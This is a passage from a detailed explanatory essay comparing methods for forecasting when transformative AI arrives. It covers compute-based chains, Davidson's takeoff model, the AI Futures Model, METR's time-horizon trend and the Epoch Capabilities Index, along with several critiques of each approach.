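On this argument, a model that can write an entire scientific paper without an expert noticing must be roughly as good at the work as the scientists it imitates. Epoch AI puts a typical paper at about 5,600 tokens and the median slowdown at 53. The reducible loss must then fall to 1.76 × 53 / 5,600, or 0.017. Under the scaling law that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 to a family of models called Chinchilla, reaching that loss takes roughly 10³¹ FLOP.

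This figure is an upper bound because text that nobody can tell from an expert's implies an expert's ability, but the ability does not require such text. A program can play brilliant Go, for example, in a style no human would use. Developers may well find a way to automate research that takes less compute than copying researchers perfectly, and *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* stresses that its method does not describe how anyone will train such a model.

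In the Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.154. That exponent shrinks errors when a forecast goes from compute to loss, as in the earlier example. The Direct Approach works backwards from a required loss to the compute needed to reach it, so the elasticity becomes 1/0.154, or about 6.5, which magnifies errors. If the necessary text is ten times longer than the forecaster thought, the model needs about three million times more compute.

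Both k and the slowdown are guesses that Epoch AI took from polls of its staff. Its 80 per cent range for k runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, a factor of 111, which the scaling law turns into 13 orders of magnitude of compute. Barnett and Besiroglu say k is probably the largest uncertainty, and Epoch AI calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective input. So the method doesn't obviously produce a narrower range than Cotra's. Its advantage is that researchers can measure some of its uncertain inputs. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and recording when they become 90 per cent sure of its origin. They also propose comparing the method's predictions for chess and Go with the compute that mastering those games took.

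Epoch AI used simulation to turn the requirement into dates. Each run draws from probability distributions for the requirement, the growth of spending, the pace of algorithmic progress, and the limits on both. A few quantities stay fixed, including the price of a leading chip ($5,000) and the starting level of spending. Transformative AI arrives in the first year when algorithmic efficiency × investment × FLOP per dollar exceeds the requirement. Because the requirement is an upper bound, Epoch AI also moves it towards 10²⁵ FLOP on the logarithmic scale, so that 10³² becomes 10³⁰. The theory does not determine the size of this adjustment. The median date was 2029, with an 80 per cent range from 2025 to 2084.

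### Adding feedback from AI research

Both of these models take the trend in chip and algorithm progress as an input. Tom Davidson's takeoff model for Open Philanthropy instead calculates that progress from research spending, with AI doing a growing share of the research. Davidson wanted to know how long the world would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

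The distance between the two milestones is measured in effective compute. Davidson's best guess, assuming 2020 algorithms, is 10³² FLOP for the lower milestone and 10³⁶ for the upper one, a gap of four orders of magnitude. The evidence is thin and conflicting. Comparing brain sizes and intelligence suggests a gap of about two orders of magnitude, while the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests about five. Davidson considers anything from one to eight possible.

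The speed comes from the growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. In the data Davidson fitted, each doubling of cumulative research spending came with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar for hardware and about 1.25 doublings of efficiency for software. Spending on the largest training run grows faster once investors "wake up", which he assumes happens when AI can automate 6 per cent of tasks. The share of the world's AI chips used for that run then triples each year until it reaches a limit.

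Automation turns the chain into a loop, because automating research tasks speeds up the research that leads to further automation. When AI takes over a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 1 − x, which multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more work on its tasks than people did, which can raise the multiplier as high as 1/(1 − x)³ under Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining human tasks limit output. Automating half of the tasks therefore makes research two to eight times faster.

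Davidson published the result at each stage of building the model, which shows how much each addition matters.

| Version | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple division, with human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, with human investment only | 12 |
| Full model, with AI automating research and the economy | 5 |
| Simulation with uncertain inputs | 4 |
| Simulation that also lets research be easier to automate than other work | 3 |

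Including automation cuts the forecast time by more than half. Davidson estimates that a model of human investment alone would be off by seven years, even with perfect data. This is the best argument for modelling every link, but it depends on his formula for automation being roughly right, and he calls parts of it, such as how much a shortage of equipment limits research, a "wild guess".

The best-guess version uses one number for each input, while the simulation draws the inputs from distributions. Eighty per cent of the simulated transitions take between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The inputs depend on one another, because the gap between partial and full automation cannot exceed the distance from today's models to full automation. If human-level AI is easy to build, the gap is small, and companies also have more room to raise spending quickly as they cross it. Both effects shorten the transition,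 and together they produce many of the transitions that take less than a year.

Davidson's simple version also shows that the crossing time is sensitive to the size of the gap, since a gap of two orders of magnitude would take two or three years to cross instead of eight. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* provides 10,000 simulated draws from the full model and what it describes as a superficial analysis of which parameters matter most.

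Davidson used the same distribution of requirements as Cotra, but his median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than her method gave. He attributes about six of those years to AI speeding up research and the economy, and about two to faster growth in spending. His model has no link for data and ignores delays in putting AI to use.

### Fitting the end of the chain to a trend

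By late 2025 forecasters had several years of measurements of what AI could do, which Cotra and Davidson had lacked. The AI Futures Model keeps most of Davidson's chain but replaces the biological estimate at its end with an extrapolated capability trend. It uses the chain to forecast how fast effective compute grows and the trend to estimate how much is needed to reach a given capability.

The model starts with projections of a leading company's compute and human workforce over time. Human and AI coders, together with compute for experiments, produce research progress, which gets harder as the easier ideas run out. Research progress raises software efficiency and therefore effective compute. The main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. After that, the model also tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments,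 until AI can do all the research.

In the December 2025 version, the developers set the requirement for the Automated Coder by extending METR's time horizon. They had to decide how the horizon grows with effective compute and how long it must be. Kwa said the first choice could move the date by two decades. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers, it moves the date by five years, from 2029 if doublings get easier to 2034 if they don't. Kokotajlo was also unsure whether a one-month horizon would be enough or a 100-year horizon would be needed. These differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings, which take almost six years at seven months each.

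The simulation draws its parameters from distributions, but comparing it with the group's previous model from April 2025 gives a better idea of the relation error. At its median settings, the new model predicts a slightly stronger coding milestone, and predicts it about five years later. About two of those years come from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone, partly because the old model left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower projected growth in compute and staff adds about one year, counting experiment compute as an input adds another, and new parameter estimates account for the last. The AI Futures Project says improving the model changed its views more than new data did.

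That is uncomfortable for people who build chains, though it also shows the method working as they hope, since they could find the faulty link and measure its effect. Eli Lifland, another developer, moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't yet found and for data shortages, which the model doesn't include.

The August 2026 revision weakened the model's dependence on the time horizon. It reports capability as an ECI score, which it treats as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute:

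ECI = 161 + 15 × (log₁₀ E − log₁₀ E₀) / g

E₀ is the effective compute of the leading models at the time of the revision, when the score was 161. The growth of effective compute, g, is measured in orders of magnitude a year, and at that time it was adding 15 points a year to the score. If g is 1.24, as the estimates of Whitfill and colleagues imply, each order of magnitude adds about 12 points. Halving the growth of effective compute halves the growth of the score. The developers chose the line to match one score and one rate of change, so the formula is more a convention for converting units than a tested law. They need a convention because effective compute has no meaning without a measure of equal performance.

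The revision locates the Automated Coder on this scale in three ways, using the time horizon, revenue and uplift. For revenue, the developers observe that the leading AI company's annual revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. For uplift, they estimate how much AI already speeds up coding and how fast that speedup is growing. Each developer then weights the three methods, with uplift getting the most weight.

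A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and a target uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the target to 32 adds less than four months. If the present uplift were only 1.04, the lowest figure he thought reasonable, the wait would be 44 months. The target matters much less here than it does for the time horizon, and the forecast depends more on the present uplift. Researchers can measure present uplift, although surveys of AI companies' staff and METR's experiments have given quite different answers.

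Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weak evidence because he chose the parameters for all three methods, and because they share a projection of effective compute, so a slowdown in chip supply would delay all of them together. The developers acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views when choosing these estimates, though they tried not to look at the results first.

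## The case for extrapolating measured capability directly

The AI Futures Model keeps the chain but takes the requirement at its end from a measured trend. Forecasters who prefer direct extrapolation drop the chain. They argue that growth in measured capability already reflects the combined effect of chips, spending, algorithms, data and post-training, along with any causes nobody has listed. When reasoning models sped up progress after 2024, the change appeared in the capability data within a few releases, and a forecaster could extend the new trend without knowing its cause.

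A chained forecast begins by extrapolating trends in chip performance, spending and algorithmic progress. A forecaster who trusts those extrapolations needs a reason not to extrapolate measured capability directly.

Estimating fewer quantities also leaves fewer places for errors to enter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a range of growth rates for algorithmic progress, which is only one link in the chain, and the top of that range is more than five times the bottom. The time horizon has doubled every 107 to 161 days since 2023 (a 95 per cent interval), so its fastest plausible growth rate is only 1.5 times the slowest. This comparison somewhat favours direct extrapolation, because the interval covers past growth and not the chance that growth will change. Even so, the AI Futures Project, whose own forecasts use chains, has called the time-horizon measure "the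 best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

### How METR measures a time horizon

For the original version of its time-horizon measurement, METR assembled 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from a list of files takes a person three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The longest tasks take around 30 hours.

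METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and timed their attempts. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For tasks without usable human times, it uses an expert's estimate.

Each AI model attempts each task several times, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a fail. It fits a logistic curve to the results, separately for each model:

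chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and the fit determines h and β. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR found that 80 per cent horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50 per cent horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. A model with a two-hour horizon and that slope would succeed on 80 per cent of 24-minute tasks, 64 per cent of one-hour tasks and 36 per cent of four-hour tasks.

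In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of h against release date for models that were the best available when they came out, and fits a straight line to the points. The slope gives the doubling time. The earlier steps don't use release dates, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out, so nothing in the measurement of h forces the points onto a line.

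A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of similar length and always failed on another third.

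### The published trends

When METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Extending the trend gave a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. METR added that its conclusion would hold even if the measurements were off by a factor of ten. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, an error of that size shifts every date by about two years.

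METR (2026) released version 1.1 in January, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR remeasured 14 models. The table gives the doubling time in days for three starting dates, with 95 per cent intervals where METR published them.

| Task suite | Models since 2019 | Models since 2023 | Models since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 196 (162–223) | 165 (129–211) | 109 |
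| Version 1.1 | 196, using the original scores for the oldest models | 131 (107–161) | 89 |

The new tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the models were mostly the same. The time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. METR believes the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

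The starting date of the trend matters more than the choice of suite. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the January release, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A horizon of 167 hours is five doublings away, which would take 2.7 years at the rate since 2019, 1.8 years at the rate since 2023 and 1.2 years at the rate since 2024. The data alone can't determine how far back to start, because a long series averages out noise but includes years when developers built models differently, while a short one depends on a handful of releases.

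By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time of models' time horizons at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, but did worse on work that needs judgement. METR's staff found that none of the AI evaluations designed by models were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The horizon trend therefore describes progress on checkable technical work, and extending it to all research requires a further assumption.

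### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

METR calculates confidence intervals for its time-horizon estimates by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts from its results and refitting the curve each time. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 was released less than three months later, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, going from 5.3 to 66 hours would take about 16 months.

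METR's time-horizon estimates for the strongest models are uncertain mainly because its test suite has too few long tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model often fails, and version 1.1 of the suite had few left. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. In early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. With so few long tasks, a handful of results can change the estimate a lot. For example, leaving out the roughly 15 per cent of tasks that are public cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven.

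The lengths of the long tasks are also mostly experts' estimates, since people had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and concluded that 80 per cent of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates will tend to be ones whose length the experts overestimated, which raises the measured horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60 per cent.

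With a logistic fit, a strong model's occasional failures on very short tasks can raise its estimated horizon. The curve would otherwise give the model an almost certain pass on these tasks, so fitting the failures makes the whole curve shallower and moves the 50 per cent point to longer tasks. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

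Such errors matter less for the doubling time if they affect all models alike, because they move the trend line up or down without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. ErnestScribbler reports that a systematic error in those times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by only about four months.

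An error in estimated task length that grows with the length of the task would change the slope of the trend. If METR's strongest professionals tended to take the hardest tasks, the lengths of those tasks would be underestimated, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. If the lengths of long tasks were overestimated, true growth would be slower than measured.

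Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the 228 tasks with a flexible curve instead of a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI barely rose across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens any forecast that takes its growth rate from models in the flat region, where GPT-4 was.

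Cotra suspects that task length may stop being a useful measure of capability for very long tasks. Few year-long projects are indivisible, and people usually split them into shorter pieces. If AI agents could do the same, a model that handled 80-hour tasks reliably might make steady progress on projects of any size, and a forecaster who assumed this required a one-year horizon would predict it too late. She thinks splitting projects this way probably won't work fully, because planning the split is itself a long task.

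### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI calculates the ECI without timing humans. It uses item-response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that accounts for the difficulty of each test. The time horizon is also based on these methods. Epoch AI sets the scale by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Nguyen and Fithian note that doing without an outside unit such as human time lets Epoch AI combine very different tests, but makes a point on the scale harder to interpret.

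Linear growth in ECI resembles exponential growth in time horizons because both multiply the odds of success on a given task by a constant factor each year. In the horizon formula, the odds are (h/t)^β, so each doubling of the horizon h multiplies them by the same factor. In item-response theory, each additional point of ability likewise multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by a constant factor.

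According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The 90 per cent interval for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, a width equal to about half a year of progress at the reasoning models' rate of 14 points a year. Measurement noise is therefore a smaller problem for ECI scores than for the longest time horizons.

The mix of benchmarks has a clearer effect. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. An index with more programming tests would show a different leader and perhaps a different slope.

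The main weakness of direct extrapolation is that it misses changes of slope, such as the one in 2024. The best model without reasoning scored about 133 in September 2024. Adding the 6 points a year that such models were gaining gives about 143 for June 2026, which is 19 points too low. More careful measurement would not have helped, because the line accurately described the models that existed then.

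### Choosing a curve

When the data bend, a forecaster has to choose which curve to extend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to only the releases up to a certain date, predicted the following months, and compared the predictions with what happened. It then moved the date forward by one release and repeated the test.

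Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of earlier data. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.

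Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. The refit in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* has a similar result for time horizons. If growth is exponential, the doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.7 to 5.1, but the data can't show whether growth is exponential. The interval therefore understates the uncertainty, and the curves diverge more the further a forecaster extends them.

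### The assumption that the causes keep growing

A capability trend reflects only the conditions that held during the period it covers. The AI Futures Project criticizes plain extrapolation for assuming that compute will keep growing as before, and the same criticism applies to every other input. Some sources of progress also run out. For example, moving compute into reinforcement learning can speed up progress only until that training takes a large share of the compute budget.

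Other causes of capability growth may increase faster than before. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Cotra, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic, measured on an internal version of the ECI, improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI doing research was probably most of the reason that the faster pace continued. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

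Cotra expects the speed-up to compound, but her argument also shows that once AI speeds up research, its contribution has to keep increasing just to hold progress at the new pace. Researchers who work faster use up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate.

The forecast dates would shift if progress sped up or slowed down. Starting from 27 hours, a one-month horizon is 2.6 doublings away. Reaching it would take about 9 months at the current rate, 18 months if the doubling time returned to seven months, and 5 months if progress became twice as fast. Reaching a one-year horizon of about 2,000 hours would take 22, 43 and 11 months at the same three rates.

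## The case that neither method can give a date

Some critics doubt that either a chain or a trend line can produce a date worth having. The more moderate ones argue that the error is large. Even so, a forecast of 2040 that could be off by 20 years is useful, because it makes 2100 unlikely. Others argue that the forecast carries no information, meaning that the forecaster would have reached the same date whether the technology was near or far.

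### A requirement that keeps moving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, makes the no-information argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with forecasters past and present. He argues that the date depends on how much compute developers have, how much they know about building AI, and how much compute an AI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extend a graph of developers' compute, but nobody has a graph of the other two quantities.

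Yudkowsky's main example is Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast. Moravec estimated from the retina that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, and projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In the dialogue, Moravec defends his date by pointing out that even an error of three orders of magnitude is only ten years of Moore's law. This defence allows for an error in the estimate, but not for the possibility that the brain's speed was the wrong quantity to estimate. Yudkowsky compares the brain's speed with its power consumption of 20 watts, since nobody expects AI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts.

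Cotra's model does halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky answers that a constant rate of decline cannot represent new methods. Applied to the past, that rate implies that researchers with 2006 techniques could have matched any AI system of 2021 by using about 50 times as much compute. But they could not have made use of the extra compute, because networks with many layers did not train properly and making networks wider helped little. The winning entry in the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because there was no standard way to turn more computation into one better model.

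Karnofsky replies in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that he uses the anchors to inform his view of the date, not as a complete forecast. Events since then are a stronger reply. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, observed in February 2026 that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning, and that researchers could still express better algorithms as a multiplier on compute, as Cotra had assumed. He regards the reasoning models of 2024 as too small a change to count as a new paradigm.

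The way AI is built has not changed in six years but could still change in the next thirty, so Yudkowsky's argument matters most for distant dates. He also expected Cotra's date of about 2050 to be too late, because the least compute needed to build an AI keeps falling as knowledge accumulates. In the dialogue, he concedes that this expectation is in tension with calling the estimate uninformative, and says that it comes from his own separate view of AI.

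### A few guesses inside a large model

According to Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Nostalgebraist criticized Cotra's model as an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If chips improve for long enough, developers will eventually have enough compute for any anchor, even a re-run of evolution. He added that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper about image recognition, and that Cotra said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

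That paper compared six models and found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. Cotra used a longer halving time of two to three years, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built yet. If her other trends stay the same and never reach their ceilings, gaining ten orders of magnitude takes about 26 years at her rate and 20 at the paper's. The anchors attracted much more criticism but matter less than they seem to. Alexander says that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-scale network with tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

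He rejects the complaint about Moore's law, since every forecast has background assumptions and Cotra's calculation still shows when the compute would arrive if they hold. But he agrees that a complicated model can depend on one or two parameters, and algorithmic progress turned out to contribute most to the forecast's error. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that Cotra entered algorithmic progress as a fixed value when it should have been a distribution.

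Forecasters can repair this fault with the sensitivity analysis described earlier, but readers who see only the finished report are in a worse position. Yudkowsky suspects that pages of alternative calculations make people trust a forecast more, even when its author lists every way it could be wrong. Nostalgebraist's argument therefore shows that a model's error can be much larger than its detail suggests, but not that the model is uninformative.

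### Curves that fit the same data

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project had published that April. One of the model's methods extended the time horizon, measured at 80 per cent success, from 15 minutes to the length a "superhuman coder" would need. In about two fifths of the simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10 per cent less time than the one before.

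If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … months. The sum never exceeds 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting length. The table applies the same arithmetic to a working month of 167 hours.

| Starting horizon | Time to reach one month if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time to reach one month if each doubling is 10% shorter |
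|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 17 years | 3.7 years |

Assuming today's AI is 60 billion times worse than it is delays the milestone by 13 years on the steady curve but by only 16 months on the accelerating one. A Reddit user who ran the group's simulation from the nanosecond start still got a most likely arrival date of mid-2026, though the median was 2035.

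Titotal also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The curves matched the data almost equally well, but one reached infinity before 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months in 2030.

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding errors. One was a bug in the formula for AI's effect on research speed. When titotal ran the formula backwards, it implied that AI tools had slowed researchers down in 2022. Fixing the bug moved the median date by about nine months. Together with other corrections, the fix moved this method's median from August 2027 to November 2029, using the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the developers. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

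The group defended the accelerating curve, which ties the speed of doubling to the AI's current ability. A forecaster who lowers the starting horizon must therefore also lengthen the first doubling. With a 15-nanosecond start, the first doubling would take about 16 years, which invalidates the nanosecond test. The group also argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, and that the horizon must grow faster than exponentially to reach infinity with a finite amount of compute.

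This argument gives a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but the date depends on when the acceleration begins. Lifland guesses, based on his own experience of coding, that it becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, which are longer than any METR has measured. The group agreed with titotal that many curves fit the data.

Direct extrapolation has the same problem, since extending a plain exponential also assumes a shape for the curve. Titotal drew six curves with arrival dates ranging from under a year away to never. Most reached a superhuman coder within ten years, because most assumed that progress would continue. The data and that assumption make a very distant date unlikely, but they don't determine a year.

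### Scores that rank models

Lewis argues that the AI scores on the vertical axis of these graphs can rank models but can't show how far apart the models are. He compares them to exam marks. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but not 50 per cent better. Degrees on a thermometer, by contrast, are equal steps, so it makes sense to say that a room warmed twice as fast this hour as last.

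The choice between a linear and a logarithmic axis can move a forecast date by decades, even though both axes rank models in the same order. Suppose the best model's horizon rises from one hour to four in a year. Extending a straight line in hours adds three hours a year and reaches 167 hours in another 54 years, while extending a straight line in the logarithm of hours gives two doublings a year and reaches 167 hours in another 2.7 years.

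Lewis thinks the raw number of hours is a poor measure of capability. On that measure, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about twelve) would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. He suggests the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. Steady gains in ability would then appear as exponential growth in horizons.

A forecaster can accept all this and still predict when the horizon will reach 167 hours. The prediction needs only a scale on which past growth was close to a straight line, and a log scale has met that condition since 2019, apart from the bend in 2024. Lewis does not object to extending a trend in its own terms, but he points out that someone must still show what the threshold means outside the test. This adds to the error in the target, which was already the larger source of uncertainty in the earlier date example.

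He also suggests that the bend in 2024 may be an artefact. METR's suite combines a set of very short, single-step tasks with a set of longer ones, and scores began to climb faster at about the time models finished the short set. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady improvement would look like a sudden acceleration. Similarly, the ECI benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The coding benchmark on which Epoch AI found no acceleration separates them less sharply.

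Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration could leave the same pattern. If he is right, the slope could change again whenever testers add a new type of task, even if AI keeps improving at the same pace.

### Tests that differ from real work

Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, argues that the time horizon is a poor measure of the work it is supposed to represent. A computer must be able to score METR's tasks, so they leave little room for judgement. They also involve no other people or agents, and few penalise a single mistake. When METR rated its original tasks for such "messiness", no model succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half.

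Witkin thinks the human times are even worse. The largest part of the original suite, 97 tasks, had only 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task. METR's staff recruited most of the participants through their own professional networks and paid them by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest. On some tasks taken from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired participants.

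The usual reply, as with other errors in task length, is that the slope of the trend does not change. If every task length were overestimated by a factor of 18, correcting the error would lower the time horizon by 4.2 doublings, or 15 months of progress at the latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling. Kwa, a main author on METR's time-horizon paper, puts the historical error at a factor of about two in each direction and says it is larger for recent models.

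Witkin answers that the inflation probably isn't uniform. Experts can't do a one-minute task much faster, but they might do a ten-hour task much faster. If the times were correct for one-minute tasks and ten times too long for ten-hour tasks, a measured rise from one minute to ten hours would be a real rise to only one hour. That is 5.9 doublings instead of 9.2, so a measured doubling time of seven months would really be 11 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this kind of error.

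Even in Witkin's best case against the graph, growth is slower but still exponential, so it doesn't follow that we can learn almost nothing from the graph, as he concludes. One reader commented under the article that sceptics should write down in advance where they expect the trend to stop carrying over to other work. In November 2026, METR reported that the models had weaker results on work that needs judgement, which supports Witkin's point about realism but not his dismissal of the trend.

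### What uncertainty implies about the date

An unreliable forecast can be too early or too late, and Cotra's was too late. Some people still take these weaknesses to mean that advanced AI must be far away. Alexander calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, in which people carry on as though nothing unusual will happen because nobody can be sure a forecast is right.

Alexander's point answers anyone who treats doubt as evidence for a late date, but not Yudkowsky, who expects early dates himself and has a different objection. In his dialogue, a character sees one biological estimate of the required compute fail and adopts another. The character then proposes widening the range around the new figure to allow for unknown errors. If the method carries no information, the middle of that range has no more support than any other value. Alexander's point shows that discarding a forecast leaves early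 dates as open as late ones, but not that the forecast is informative.

The value of a rough forecast depends on what it rules out. Alexander's earlier essay, *Biological Anchors*, gives Cotra's estimates of the chance of transformative AI as 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. On these figures, transformative AI was about three times as likely to arrive in a typical year between 2031 and 2052 as in one later in the century. Karnofsky values the method for rough limits of this kind, although he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of it.

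Titotal prefers plans that work under extreme uncertainty, and the AI Futures Project agrees. Lifland adds that people still need rough probabilities to make such plans. A law degree takes years to become useful, so someone who refuses to estimate when AI might do legal work and enrolls as if the question didn't matter is in effect assuming a late date.

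## Do chip forecasts tell us how large training runs will be?

Chained models begin with chips because the data there are best. But even a perfect chip forecast would give only the world's total computing power, and the next step in the chain requires the size of a single training run. That size also depends on how many chips companies buy, how many they keep for research and how many they use to train one model.

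### How accurate industrial laws are

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well a generalised Moore's law would have forecast the cost of 53 technologies. They treat the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock that later years don't undo. A forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of the typical yearly shock, is then:

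squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the brackets comes from new shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift, which recurs every year. The fraction in front allows for uncertainty about the size of the shocks and is close to 1 when the record is long.

Transistor costs fell by 39 per cent a year over 38 years, with a typical shock of 0.24 in the logarithm of cost. Putting that shock into the formula gives the following margins of error, each equal to one standard deviation.

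| Length of record | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 yearly changes | factor of 1.5 | factor of 2.9 | factor of 6.4 |
| 15 yearly changes | factor of 1.3 | factor of 2.0 | factor of 2.9 |
| 37 yearly changes | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.8 | factor of 2.4 |

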